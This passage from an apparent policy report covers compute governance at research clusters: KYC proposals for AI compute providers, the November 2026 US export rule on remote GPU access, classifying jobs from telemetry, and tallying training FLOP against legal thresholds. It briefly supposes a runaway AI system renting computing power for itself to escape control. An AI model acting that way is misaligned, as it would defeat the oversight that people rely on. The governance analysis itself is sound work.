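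Honest researchers also have to find declaring their projects worthwhile. If declaring a project delays it by a month, people will say nothing. The operator can promise declared projects fewer interruptions and accept small changes by email. The collected declarations are sensitive too, since together they list where a university keeps its malware and who studies dangerous model outputs. Only the people who handle alerts need to read the declarations, and they should store them off the cluster, like the spare copy of the login history.

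### The argument over know-your-customer rules

Egan and Heim designed their scheme for the companies that supply computing for frontier AI, mostly large clouds, rather than for university clusters. They wanted the US government to impose KYC on these companies because the companies had no duty to verify customers' identities before providing advanced AI computing.

Under Egan and Heim's plan, the government would set a threshold in total FLOP, at first around the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. Providers already count chip-hours for billing and can convert them into FLOP. A provider would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold and complete its checks before a customer crossed it. It would report any customer that matched a high-risk profile to the Commerce Department, which could order it to cut off a customer that broke the rules. Providers would also keep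 records of whom they had served and refused. Egan and Heim add in a footnote that checks on legal identity might stop a runaway AI system from renting computers for itself.

The obvious objection is cost. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. They replied that a high threshold would affect only a few customers, served by a few rich providers. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, and a company that can spend that much can also afford some compliance costs. They expected the number of models above the threshold to grow and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly.

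This reply does not work for a research facility, because its jobs are far too small to reach such a threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold enough to catch the misuse it worries about, such as training a small biological model, the burden returns. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss smaller dangerous models, which they would leave to other safeguards.

They also suggest a two-tier version, in which every customer gets a light check and only the largest get a thorough one. This suits research facilities better, provided that they consider the sensitivity of the work as well as its size. Suppose a facility admits 900 projects a year and spends 20 minutes on a basic check of each, or 300 hours in total. If 5% need a further three hours each, that adds 135 hours, bringing the total to about a quarter of one full-time post. Giving every project the full three hours and 20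 minutes would take 3,000 hours, or nearly two posts. These times are guesses, but a small programme could probably manage the two-tier checks and would struggle to check every project thoroughly.

Privacy is a harder problem. Customers do not want a cloud company to look at their data or unreleased models. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only what a provider already knows from orders and bills, such as the number and type of chips, how they are connected, and how long the customer uses them. This is a good answer for code and data, but it does not address the birth dates, home addresses and identity numbers that the scheme would collect from owners and key staff. A university that adopted similar checks would have to protect a new file of personal details.

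Egan and Heim also recognise that if only the United States imposed KYC, the customers who care most about privacy could move to countries with lighter rules, and American providers would lose business and influence. They therefore say the United States should persuade other countries to adopt similar schemes, using its control over chip exports as a last resort. They also argue that KYC would do less damage than a blanket ban on Chinese customers, because a provider can switch off rented computing at any time but cannot take back an exported chip.

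The part of this reply that relies on other governments was a hope in 2023. Research facilities also lose users less visibly. A doctoral student who gives up on a long application form makes do with her department's two GPUs or picks a smaller question, and the facility never learns that she was interested. Counting the applications that people start but don't finish would give an operator a hint of how many users it is losing.

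### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The United States has since brought some KYC into computing by a different route, export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, issued an interim final rule titled "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule appeared in the Federal Register and took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027.

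Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but appeared free to rent time on them in other countries. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop this workaround. The new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations therefore covers chips bound for, or already in, data centres outside the United States. Anyone who exports or transfers them needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate Total Processing Performance" (TPP). Knowing includes being aware that this is highly probable. The rule covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia and Iran.

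TPP measures a chip's speed as its peak number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It would take 758 H100s to cross the threshold of 12 million. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same number for the H100 and 334 for the newer B200. The older A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16, or 4,992, so it would take 2,404 of them.

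The threshold applies to the computing that covered companies can use, not to the size of the data centre. A foreign university could own 3,000 H100s and stay below the threshold if no covered company had access. Total processing performance (TPP) measures speed, so converting the threshold into a total number of FLOP requires knowing how long the chips run.

| Facility or partner | Position under the rule |
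|---|---|
| Cluster in the United States, including NAIRR's machines at American centres | Outside section 744.24, because nobody has exported the chips |
| University cluster abroad with no users from covered companies | No licence needed under section 744.24, but chip suppliers will ask about its users |
| Facility abroad that serves covered companies | Licence needed if their combined access exceeds 12 million TPP, even for chips installed earlier |
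| Group of linked clusters abroad | Access may count together if the sites share resources and workloads as a unified whole |
| Chinese university or visiting student with access to a facility abroad | Unclear, because the rule refers to "companies" |
| Cluster in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Chips need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |

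The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so National Law Review concludes that it doesn't cover renting out computing from inside the United States. The older sanctions and export rules still apply to American facilities, so the list checks remain necessary. Research credits at a commercial cloud are a borderline case because the cloud company may run the job in another country, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds no exception for foreign data centres that American companies operate. The cloud company would be responsible for the licence, but it may ask the research programme who the users are.

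It is unclear whether universities are covered, which matters to facilities abroad with Chinese partners. The ordinary meaning of "company" probably doesn't include a public university, let alone a student, but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the covered users more broadly, as entities located in the listed countries or owned or controlled by people there. An operator whose Chinese academic partners have access to hundreds of advanced chips should get legal advice, though a single visiting student using four GPUs is far below the threshold.

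Most foreign research facilities will probably notice the rule when they try to buy hardware. To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether people in the listed countries own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. A university that has only its users' email addresses could therefore find it harder to buy GPUs, even if every user is a local student.

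The duties continue after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must warn recipients that a later change to restricted use will need authorisation. The rule also covers access through an intermediary, and Jones Day adds that it can apply when somebody uses the chips to train a model for a covered company. A facility abroad should therefore ask applicants who is paying for the work and who will receive the trained model. Data centres already providing this much computing to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

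Partners in some countries face additional requirements. Suppliers now generally need a licence for the chips themselves when the buyer is a public university in Singapore or Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved organisations. Under an earlier BIS rule of 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), recipients of certain licensed chips in China must run rigorous KYC checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

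The November rule may not last in its present form. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its authority to remote access through cloud services, which suggests that BIS thought it needed a new law. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November. Unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

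BIS also claims that an older section of the regulations has, since 2023, required a licence when a covered company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing. It wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past arrangements open to challenge. A court might agree, or BIS might change the rule after reading the comments. Research institutions with foreign partners could use the comment period to ask whether a university counts as a company.

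## Reading machine signals and classifying jobs

To check whether a project's jobs match its description, staff need to know what the jobs are doing. Reading every user's code would take far too long, so they use workload classification, which means inferring the type of job from the traces it leaves on the machines. These traces range from revealing almost nothing about the researcher to revealing nearly everything, so it makes sense to learn how well the less revealing ones can identify jobs before collecting more.

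### Six signals and what they reveal

| Signal | What it shows | What it costs | What it exposes about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler records | Who used which machines, and for how long | Almost nothing, because the scheduler needs them anyway | Working habits, and whatever the user puts in a job's name |
| Rack power | The total load on a group of machines; sometimes a familiar program | One sensor per rack, and sample runs of known programs | Very little until someone matches it with the scheduler's records |
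| Accelerator counters | How hard each GPU works, at what kind of arithmetic, and in what rhythm | Storage, and staff time to interpret the readings | How the job behaves and how well the user's code runs |
| Network volumes | How much data moves between machines or leaves the facility | Little for totals, more for a record of each connection | The size and timing of transfers; with addresses, the outside services she uses |
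| Identification of programs | The name or family of the software | Extra code that runs alongside each job, and a collection of known programs | Research methods, including tools she has not published |
| Inspection of code and data | Possibly the purpose of the work | Hours of expert time for each job | Unpublished ideas, personal data and partners' secrets |

The ranking is rough. Rack power reveals less about any one person than the scheduler's records do, but the facility has to keep those records anyway, so using them doesn't add to the data it holds.

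Scheduler records often reveal little about what a job does. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) points out that they often give only the program's name, which may be "a.out", the default when nobody picks a name. A Python job may be listed only as Python. The records can also overstate how much computing someone did. On Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the scheduler assigns GPUs in sets of four even to users who ask for fewer. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) found that 12% of the four-GPU jobs never used three of their GPUs. For those jobs, the log shows at least four times as many GPU-hours as were used.

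Some programs never reach the scheduler. *Unveiling User Behavior on Summit Login Nodes as a User* (2022) identified 41 people who ran programs on the login nodes of Summit, an American supercomputer, without ever submitting a job.

Accelerator counters fill some of these gaps. Perlmutter's operators read a set of them every ten seconds, and Cankur and colleagues used the readings to study 75,703 jobs from March 2025. The readings carry no job number, so the researchers matched them to jobs by machine and time to see what arithmetic each job used. About 44% of the jobs used only double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, which physical simulations often need and AI training rarely does. Another 18% used it together with tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices quickly. AI training depends heavily on tensor cores, but some simulations use them too, so their use does not prove that a job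 is AI work.

Matching readings to jobs by machine and time is unreliable when several jobs share a GPU. Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, tried to measure an idle GPU on a shared cluster and got readings of 99% utilisation because other people's jobs were running on it. They had to reserve the GPU to get clean data. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) describes a system that partly solves this problem. It splits each machine's readings at the times when jobs start and stop, compares machines working on the same job, and ranks the jobs that could have caused an odd reading. The operator gets the whole ranked list, which should make it easier to notice when the top two jobs are almost equally likely.

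Counter readings take little storage space. Nine counters read once a second on 800 GPUs produce 9 × 800 × 86,400, or about 620 million readings a day, which is roughly 2.5 gigabytes at four bytes each. But finer measurements can slow jobs considerably. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a method that relies on a debugging tool and adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time. With that tool attached, the 42-minute protein job in the earlier example would take at least nine hours.

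Heavy network traffic between GPUs in a cluster suggests that they are working on one problem together, but does not reveal which problem. Traffic leaving the facility can alert staff to a large export of data, but a trained model may be too small to stand out. The protein model's 650 million parameters take up 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes each, and researchers routinely download results of that size.

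Inspection is the only signal in the table that might reveal why someone is running a job, though it often fails to. Copos and Peisert note that automatic analysis of source code is usually incomplete, and that closely monitoring a running program slows it down. Staff can read the script, but it may just load a file of protein sequences that only a biologist could interpret. Confidential computing would prevent staff from inspecting the job at all. Inspection is best kept for jobs that staff have a specific reason to doubt.

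### Recognising a program by its power draw

Copos and Peisert wanted to identify programs without installing anything on the machines that ran them. They did the work at Lawrence Berkeley between 2015 and 2017, on a rack of 36 nodes with ordinary processors and no GPUs, so their results are mainly of historical interest for AI facilities. One sensor recorded the electric current going into the whole rack 120 times a second.

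They ran 12 benchmark programs, which imitate common scientific calculations, 50 times each. They cut the recordings into two-second windows, took the windows four at a time, and summarised the level, variation and repeating patterns in each group. They used these summaries to train a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each vote on which program is running. Two programs finished too quickly to test, which left ten.

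Precision is how often the method is right when it identifies a recording as a given program, and recall is the share of that program's recordings that the method finds. Copos and Peisert report precision and recall as high as 90% for most programs when only one program was running on the rack. Individual results varied widely.

| Program | Type of calculation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
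| AMG | Solving large systems of equations | 100% | 100% |
| BT | Fluid dynamics | 94% | 97% |
| MG | Solving equations on several grids | 100% | 55% |
| IS | Sorting whole numbers | 17% | 100% |
| CG | Solving equations by repeated approximation | 50% | 3% |

The method found every recording of the sorting program, but five out of six recordings it gave that label were of other programs. It missed nearly all the recordings of CG, often confusing it with two other programs. It did best on programs that draw a lot of power or have a distinctive rhythm.

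Racks rarely run one program at a time, so Copos and Peisert added recordings together to imitate a busy rack. They could still identify one heavy program, MiniFE, with precision and recall of about 93% when ten other programs were mixed in, but other programs quickly became harder to identify as recordings were added. Because the sensor measures everybody's jobs at once, staff also need the scheduler's records to work out whose job a detected program might be.

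The random forest could only label a job as one of the programs it had been trained on. Copos and Peisert thought this acceptable because, on many scientific clusters, between 10 and 50 applications account for 60% to 80% of the work. An AI facility where every doctoral student edits her own training script has no such short list of applications. Copos and Peisert also ran each benchmark with the same input every time, which researchers seldom do. Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and found no published study that had measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training.

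### Recognising a program by its file

An operator can look at the program file instead. The simplest method is to compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the file changes. This finds exact copies of a program but misses versions that have a bug fix or were built with a different compiler. Jakobsche and Ciorba therefore used fuzzy hashes, which change only a little when the file changes a little. Comparing two fuzzy hashes gives a similarity score from 0 to 100.

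For each program, the researchers made fuzzy hashes of the whole file, the readable text inside it, and the names of its functions and variables. A random forest then used similarity scores between hashes to classify each file by application. The function names accounted for almost 80% of the weight, probably because programmers tend to keep them from one version to the next.

Jakobsche and Ciorba tested this on 5,333 files from 92 applications installed on a cluster at the University of Basel. They kept 19 of the applications out of the training data, so that the test included unfamiliar software. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90%. The more interesting result for monitoring is that the method correctly labelled about 640 of the 852 unfamiliar files (75%) "unknown". It also gave that label by mistake to roughly 55 of the 1,793 familiar files (3%), so 92% of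 the files labelled "unknown" really were unfamiliar.

A few of the errors came from untidy records. The cluster had versions of one gene-finding program in two folders, "Augustus" and "AUGUSTUS", and the researchers' software treated them as separate applications, one familiar and one not. The test included no malicious programs and none that users had compiled themselves. It shows that fuzzy hashes can sort the software a facility has installed, but gives little evidence of how well they would catch a cryptocurrency miner.

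In *SIREN*, Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025) applied fuzzy hashing to real jobs on LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland. SIREN loads a small piece of code with each program, and that code sends the program's location, libraries, compiler and fuzzy hashes to a database. Between December 2024 and March 2025, twelve volunteers ran 13,448 jobs containing about 2.3 million processes (running programs), though one of them accounted for 11,782 of the jobs.

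Jakobsche and colleagues could label almost all the software in the users' own folders from file and folder names. One program's names did not identify it, but its hashes matched a file from ICON, a weather and climate model, with a score of 100 on all six characteristics they compared. The libraries it loaded also suggested climate work. This was one success, however, and the researchers did not measure error rates in the LUMI trial, which used real jobs, so it is unclear how often SIREN would get such a match wrong. The Basel test did measure error rates, but on a tidy collection of installed software.

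The trial shows why exact hashes are not enough to identify research software. One user ran 175 different versions of the ICON program file, and a system that compared exact hashes would have treated nearly every one as a new program.

The Basel method cannot distinguish between Python scripts, which is a serious gap at an AI facility, where most training code is in Python. SIREN goes further by making a fuzzy hash of the script and listing the packages it imports. From a deep-learning package such as PyTorch, staff could infer that a job probably involves AI, but not what the AI is for. The hash doesn't disclose the script's text, but anyone who has a copy of a script could use the database to find out who has been running something similar, which matters if the script belongs to a rival research group.

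SIREN also misses programs inside containers, which bundle software with everything it needs to run and are popular for AI work. And because it was voluntary, a user with something to hide could leave it off. To catch misuse, an operator would have to run it for everyone, and researchers might object to that more than the 12 volunteers did.

### From nine counters to a label

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, from June 2026, uses readings from a GPU to estimate whether the GPU is training a model, which is a narrower question than the program studies addressed. Regulators might want this information to enforce rules on large training runs.

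The monitoring software starts by reading nine GPU counters once a second. They record how busy the processor and memory are, their clock speeds, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, and how much data the GPU sends to and receives from the rest of the computer. Nvidia's standard management library provides all nine, and reading them does not measurably slow the job.

The software then groups the readings into 30-second windows. A new window starts every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap. Each contains 30 readings of nine counters, or 270 numbers.

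Next, it reduces these numbers to 166 features that summarise the window. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, such as the average, maximum and spread of each counter. Another 15 measure whether utilisation, power and memory use repeat every one to 20 seconds. The rest include how power relates to utilisation, whether memory use is still growing, and how much of the time the GPU is idle.

Patterns over time matter because training repeats a cycle. The model makes predictions, the program works out how each parameter should change to improve them, and then it updates the parameters. Inference needs only the predictions. Working out the changes takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the predictions, so training takes about three times as much computing as inference on the same data. But an operator seldom knows how much data a job has processed, so high energy use could mean training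 or a lot of inference.

A snapshot of chip activity also does not reliably distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations and calculated how much arithmetic each performed per byte moved through memory. In 101 of them (35%), the result fell in the same range as training.

A random forest of 400 decision trees then uses the features to estimate the probability that the window shows training. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the power draw varies by more than a certain amount, and its tests are derived from a different random sample of the training data. In the version that Rahman and Tajdari recommend for deployment, one forest first separates machine learning from other jobs, and a second separates training from inference. The second forest is not given absolute levels of power or memory, so its results cannot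 depend on how much power a particular GPU model usually draws.

Finally, the operator chooses a decision threshold, which can be changed without retraining the classifier. If the probability is 0.7, the window counts as training at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training might set it low, while a compute provider that wants to avoid disturbing its customers might set it high.

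To test the method, the researchers carried out 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. There were 867 training runs and 352 inference runs. The other 185 included simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle GPUs. The researchers divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. They kept all the windows from one run in the same group, so they never tested the classifier on a run used to train it.

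The classifier labelled 98.2% of the 26,496 windows correctly (its accuracy) and got about 470 wrong. It found 98.9% of the windows of real training (its recall) and mislabelled 3.06% of the other windows as training (its false-positive rate). In misuse monitoring, the false-positive rate usually means the share of legitimate jobs that a test wrongly flags. Here it measures only how often the classifier mistakes other work for training, and both kinds of work may be legitimate.

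Accuracy also depends on the mix of jobs. More than half of the test windows showed training, which the classifier recognises slightly better than everything else. On a cluster with hardly any training, the same classifier would be right about 97% of the time.

These rates are for individual windows, and a one-hour job on one GPU produces 239 of them. If the job is not training, a rate of 3.06% means about seven wrong labels on average, although errors probably cluster in a few unusual jobs, with none in most. An operator should therefore judge a job by all its windows together. The share of alerts that are real also depends on how rare the misuse is, and detection is less reliable when a user deliberately disguises a job.

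The method assumes that nobody has tampered with the counters. That is reasonable for a facility that owns its machines and controls the software that reads the counters, but a regulator who distrusts the operator cannot rely on it. Some researchers are working on the regulator's problem. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores measurements that could still work if neither the computer nor the GPU can be trusted. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) attaches a probe to a GPU's power supply and draws on 1,610 recordings. An operator that only wants to know what its own users are running needs neither technique.

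### When the chips or the software change

A classifier learns from examples, so it can become inaccurate when a facility buys new GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari measured this by training a classifier on one GPU model and testing it on another. Accuracy was consistently above 90% when both were data-centre chips, but often fell below 50%, no better than chance, when the classifier was trained on a laptop or desktop chip and tested on a data-centre chip. A university that develops a classifier on its lab's desktop GPUs should not expect it to work on the cluster.

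Training on a variety of GPU models largely solved the problem. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy on undisguised jobs was above 99%, whichever model was left out. An operator could therefore train a classifier on readings from other facilities before a new machine opens, though the evidence covers only Nvidia GPUs released since 2020 and jobs on a single computer with up to eight of them. LUMI has about 12,000 GPUs made by AMD, whose counters they did not test. They also did not test training spread over several computers, which they expect to be distinctive because it requires so much communication.

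Infrequent readings can cause errors too. Perlmutter's operators record the counters every ten seconds, so a 30-second window there would hold three readings of each counter instead of 30. Patterns that repeat every second or two would disappear. Rahman and Tajdari leave other sampling rates to future work, so an operator with slower readings would have to take them more often or retrain and retest the classifier.

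According to *HPCClusterScape* (2023), GPU use during training varies with the training strategy and the source code. A program that processes large batches of data may keep a GPU busy for a long time and pause only briefly to check the model's progress, while another program's GPU use may rise and fall constantly. A student who changes the batch size to avoid running out of memory could change her job's pattern of GPU use without changing her research.

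When Rahman and Tajdari held back all the runs of one undisguised workload at a time, the classifier still labelled the missing workload correctly 97.6% of the time on average. That is encouraging, but the workloads a facility's users devise next year will probably be less familiar to the classifier than one held back from the researchers' own collection. The collection also had notable gaps, including data preparation and models that serve many users at once. Ansari cites an earlier classifier that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, again in cooperative conditions. High accuracy on an old test set doesn't show that a classifier will recognise designs developed later.

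A facility can check for this by keeping a small set of jobs whose type staff already know, running them after every major change to the hardware or software, and seeing whether the classifier still labels them correctly. With 40 half-hour jobs on one GPU each, the check takes only 20 GPU-hours. Letting the classifier label a job "unknown", as Jakobsche and Ciorba's does, would also help, because unfamiliar jobs would not have to be assigned to the nearest category.

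### Comparing a job with its project

Knowing that a job is a training run helps a regulator look for undeclared training, but it is nearly useless for spotting misuse at an AI research facility, because most users there are training models.

By the odds rule from the protein example, learning that a job is training is only weak evidence of misuse. Suppose that 70% of legitimate jobs on an AI cluster are training, and that the misuse the operator worries about always involves training. The training label is then 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, times as likely for misuse as for legitimate work. If the operator thought one job in 100,000 was misuse, a training label would raise the estimate to only about 1.4 in 100,000, even if the classifier never made a mistake.

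Now suppose that a job belongs to a project that declared only inference, and that 2% of the legitimate jobs in such projects turn out to be training. A "training" label is then 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50, times as likely for misuse as for legitimate work, and the estimated chance of misuse rises to one in 2,000. With these invented figures, the job is still almost certainly legitimate, but a short email to the project's lead is easier to justify. The classifier and its error rate are the same as in the first case, so the higher estimate comes from the project's declaration.

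| Declared work | What the signals show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to read medical scans | Training on four GPUs for 30 hours | The job fits the project, and staff need do nothing |
| Running a finished language model to sort historical letters | Training on eight GPUs for six days | The team may have decided to fine-tune the model, so staff should ask |
| Simulating the flow of air over a wing | Heavy use of tensor cores, little double-precision arithmetic, and PyTorch among the loaded packages | The team may be training a model to imitate the simulation, and the description needs updating |
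| Training a protein model on a named public dataset | Training of the expected size with the expected program | The job fits, although the data could be different |

To compare jobs with projects in this way, staff need to turn each project description into a few expectations, such as whether the project will train models or run inference, the usual number of GPUs, the likely hours and the main software. A full NAIRR proposal contains most of this, but an ACCESS overview of three or four sentences may not. In that case, the operator could wait for the first few weeks of jobs and ask the project's lead to confirm that they are typical. This creates a baseline without another form, but if the lead is dishonest, the baseline may include misuse from the start.

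A week of jobs is a better basis for comparison than a single job, because researchers test things, make mistakes and start again, so one odd label means very little. If the type of work, the number of GPUs and the software have all changed over a week, there is a better reason to ask the researcher about it, and the three changes together are less likely to be a classifier error than any one alone.

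Most of this needs only scheduler records and accelerator counters. Program identification helps when those leave real doubt, for example when a project has declared a simulation but the counters suggest training. None of these signals would show that the user in the last row of the table had swapped the public dataset for a harmful one, for the same reason that telemetry could not distinguish the two protein jobs discussed earlier.

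## Adding up compute across accounts and facilities

A job that matches its project can still be part of something larger. A research team may have an allocation at its university, another on a national machine and credits at a commercial cloud, and each operator sees only its own share. Under laws on AI models, all the computing that goes into a model counts, wherever it takes place. To check a project against such a law, or to find out how big it is, somebody has to convert each facility's records into FLOP and add them together.

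### From GPU-hours to FLOP

The usual formula multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes this method for audits of cloud providers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends it to European regulators, partly because developers can use it without disclosing how they designed their models.

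Peak speed comes from the chip's data sheet, and utilisation is the share of that peak a job achieves. Suppose 64 accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP a second (roughly an Nvidia H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic), run for 30 days at 40% utilisation. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the job performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 64, or about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The scheduler's log gives the operator the number of accelerators and the time. The operator usually has to guess the other two. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language-model training between 20% and 60%, and chips typically work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. For the same 64 accelerators and the same 30 days, the total could be any of these:

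| Utilisation | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 40% | 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 60% | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP |

The highest figure is six times the lowest, and the scheduler's record would be identical in every case.

The standard utilisation counter on Nvidia GPUs measures how much of the time the GPU was doing anything at all, so it can overstate the utilisation the formula needs. The counter can read 99% for a GPU that spends most of a calculation waiting for its memory and reaches only a third of its peak speed. Putting 99% into the formula would give 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the example job, about two and a half times the true figure if the real utilisation was 40%. Calculating the real utilisation requires the model's design and the number of tokens it processes each second, which the operator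 seldom has. As a fallback, Avellar and Grunewald multiply the billed hours by a default utilisation or estimate the work from power draw. A default of 40% is off by at most a factor of two if the true value is between 20% and 60%.

The estimate is less accurate when programs share a GPU. Erben and colleagues point out that a GPU cannot report utilisation separately for each program, and they recommend assuming the smallest number format when the programs use different ones. They accept that this may make the total too high. GPU hours can also be too high, as they are for jobs on Perlmutter that leave three of their four GPUs idle.

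An operator who needs a better figure can ask the team for the model's parameter count and the number of training tokens, then apply the rule from the protein example, six FLOP per parameter per token. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is close to the 40% estimate. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two, and suggest that regulators treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of misreporting. A research facility should be slower to suspect misreporting, because its hours include every failed run, while the team's numbers probably describe only the successful one.

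### What the legal thresholds mean for a research cluster

The table shows how long it would take to reach the main thresholds at 40% utilisation with either the 64 accelerators above or the NAIRR-sized cluster of 800 A100s from the earlier example.

| Threshold | Where it applies | 64 accelerators | 800 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP, mainly on biological sequences | US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | 45 days | 12 days |
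| 10^23 FLOP, for a model that can generate text, audio, images or video | EU guidelines on what counts as a general-purpose model | 45 days | 12 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, presumption that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk | 12 years | 3 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | Executive Order 14110; California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 124 years | 32 years |

California's act took effect in January 2026, after the governor had vetoed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The basic duties are documentation and transparency. For models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the developer must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the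 model secure.

The executive order also had a threshold for whole data centres. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* gives it as 10^20 FLOP a second with networking of 100 gigabits a second. Reaching 10^20 FLOP a second would take about 100,000 H100s at peak performance, far more than any academic cluster has.

At an ordinary research facility, only the thresholds of 10^23 matter, but the largest public machines could reach higher ones. LUMI has about 12,000 GPUs, each with a peak of roughly 3.8 × 10^14 FLOP a second, so at 40% utilisation the whole machine could perform 10^25 FLOP in about nine weeks. The staff would know if a team used all of LUMI for that long, so they could help most by making sure the team knows about the law.

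The duties fall on whoever provides the model to others, not on the facility where it was trained. The AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, but a team that releases its model to the public may lose that exemption, perhaps without realising it. An operator could help by sending each project its estimated FLOP total when the allocation ends.

An operator's total will normally be higher than the figure the law requires for work done at that facility, because it includes all the computing done there, even tests and abandoned runs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published figures cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which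 is training data that another model has written. Erben and colleagues would leave synthetic data out, though they acknowledge that the act's preamble lists it.

### Capable models with small totals

A facility's total can also be far too low because it leaves out computing that someone else did earlier. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If a student downloads it and fine-tunes it with 10^21 FLOP, the facility records only the 10^21. The resulting model took about 38,000 times that much compute to train, and it may be as capable as any other model on the cluster.

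Distillation has a similar effect. A small model that learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model needs less data and computing than it would on its own. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that recommendations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contain a loophole that would let developers leave the teacher's training out of the count.

Even when everyone agrees on which computing to count, two models with equal totals may differ widely in what they can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of reasoning training, which comes after pre-training and makes a model better at solving problems. A FLOP spent at that stage does not add the same amount of capability as one spent earlier.

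Fixed thresholds also become less demanding as methods improve, because a given level of capability takes less computing to reach. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed falls to a third each year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research estimating that it halves every nine months. If either trend continued, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^23 in four to five years, which the cluster of 800 A100s could perform in 12 days.

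*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), explains how falling costs affect rules meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them. As hardware improves and knowledge spreads, more actors find a capability worth acquiring once someone has demonstrated it. The study's framework is a stylised economic model rather than a forecast, and it does not estimate how soon any particular capability will reach a university cluster.

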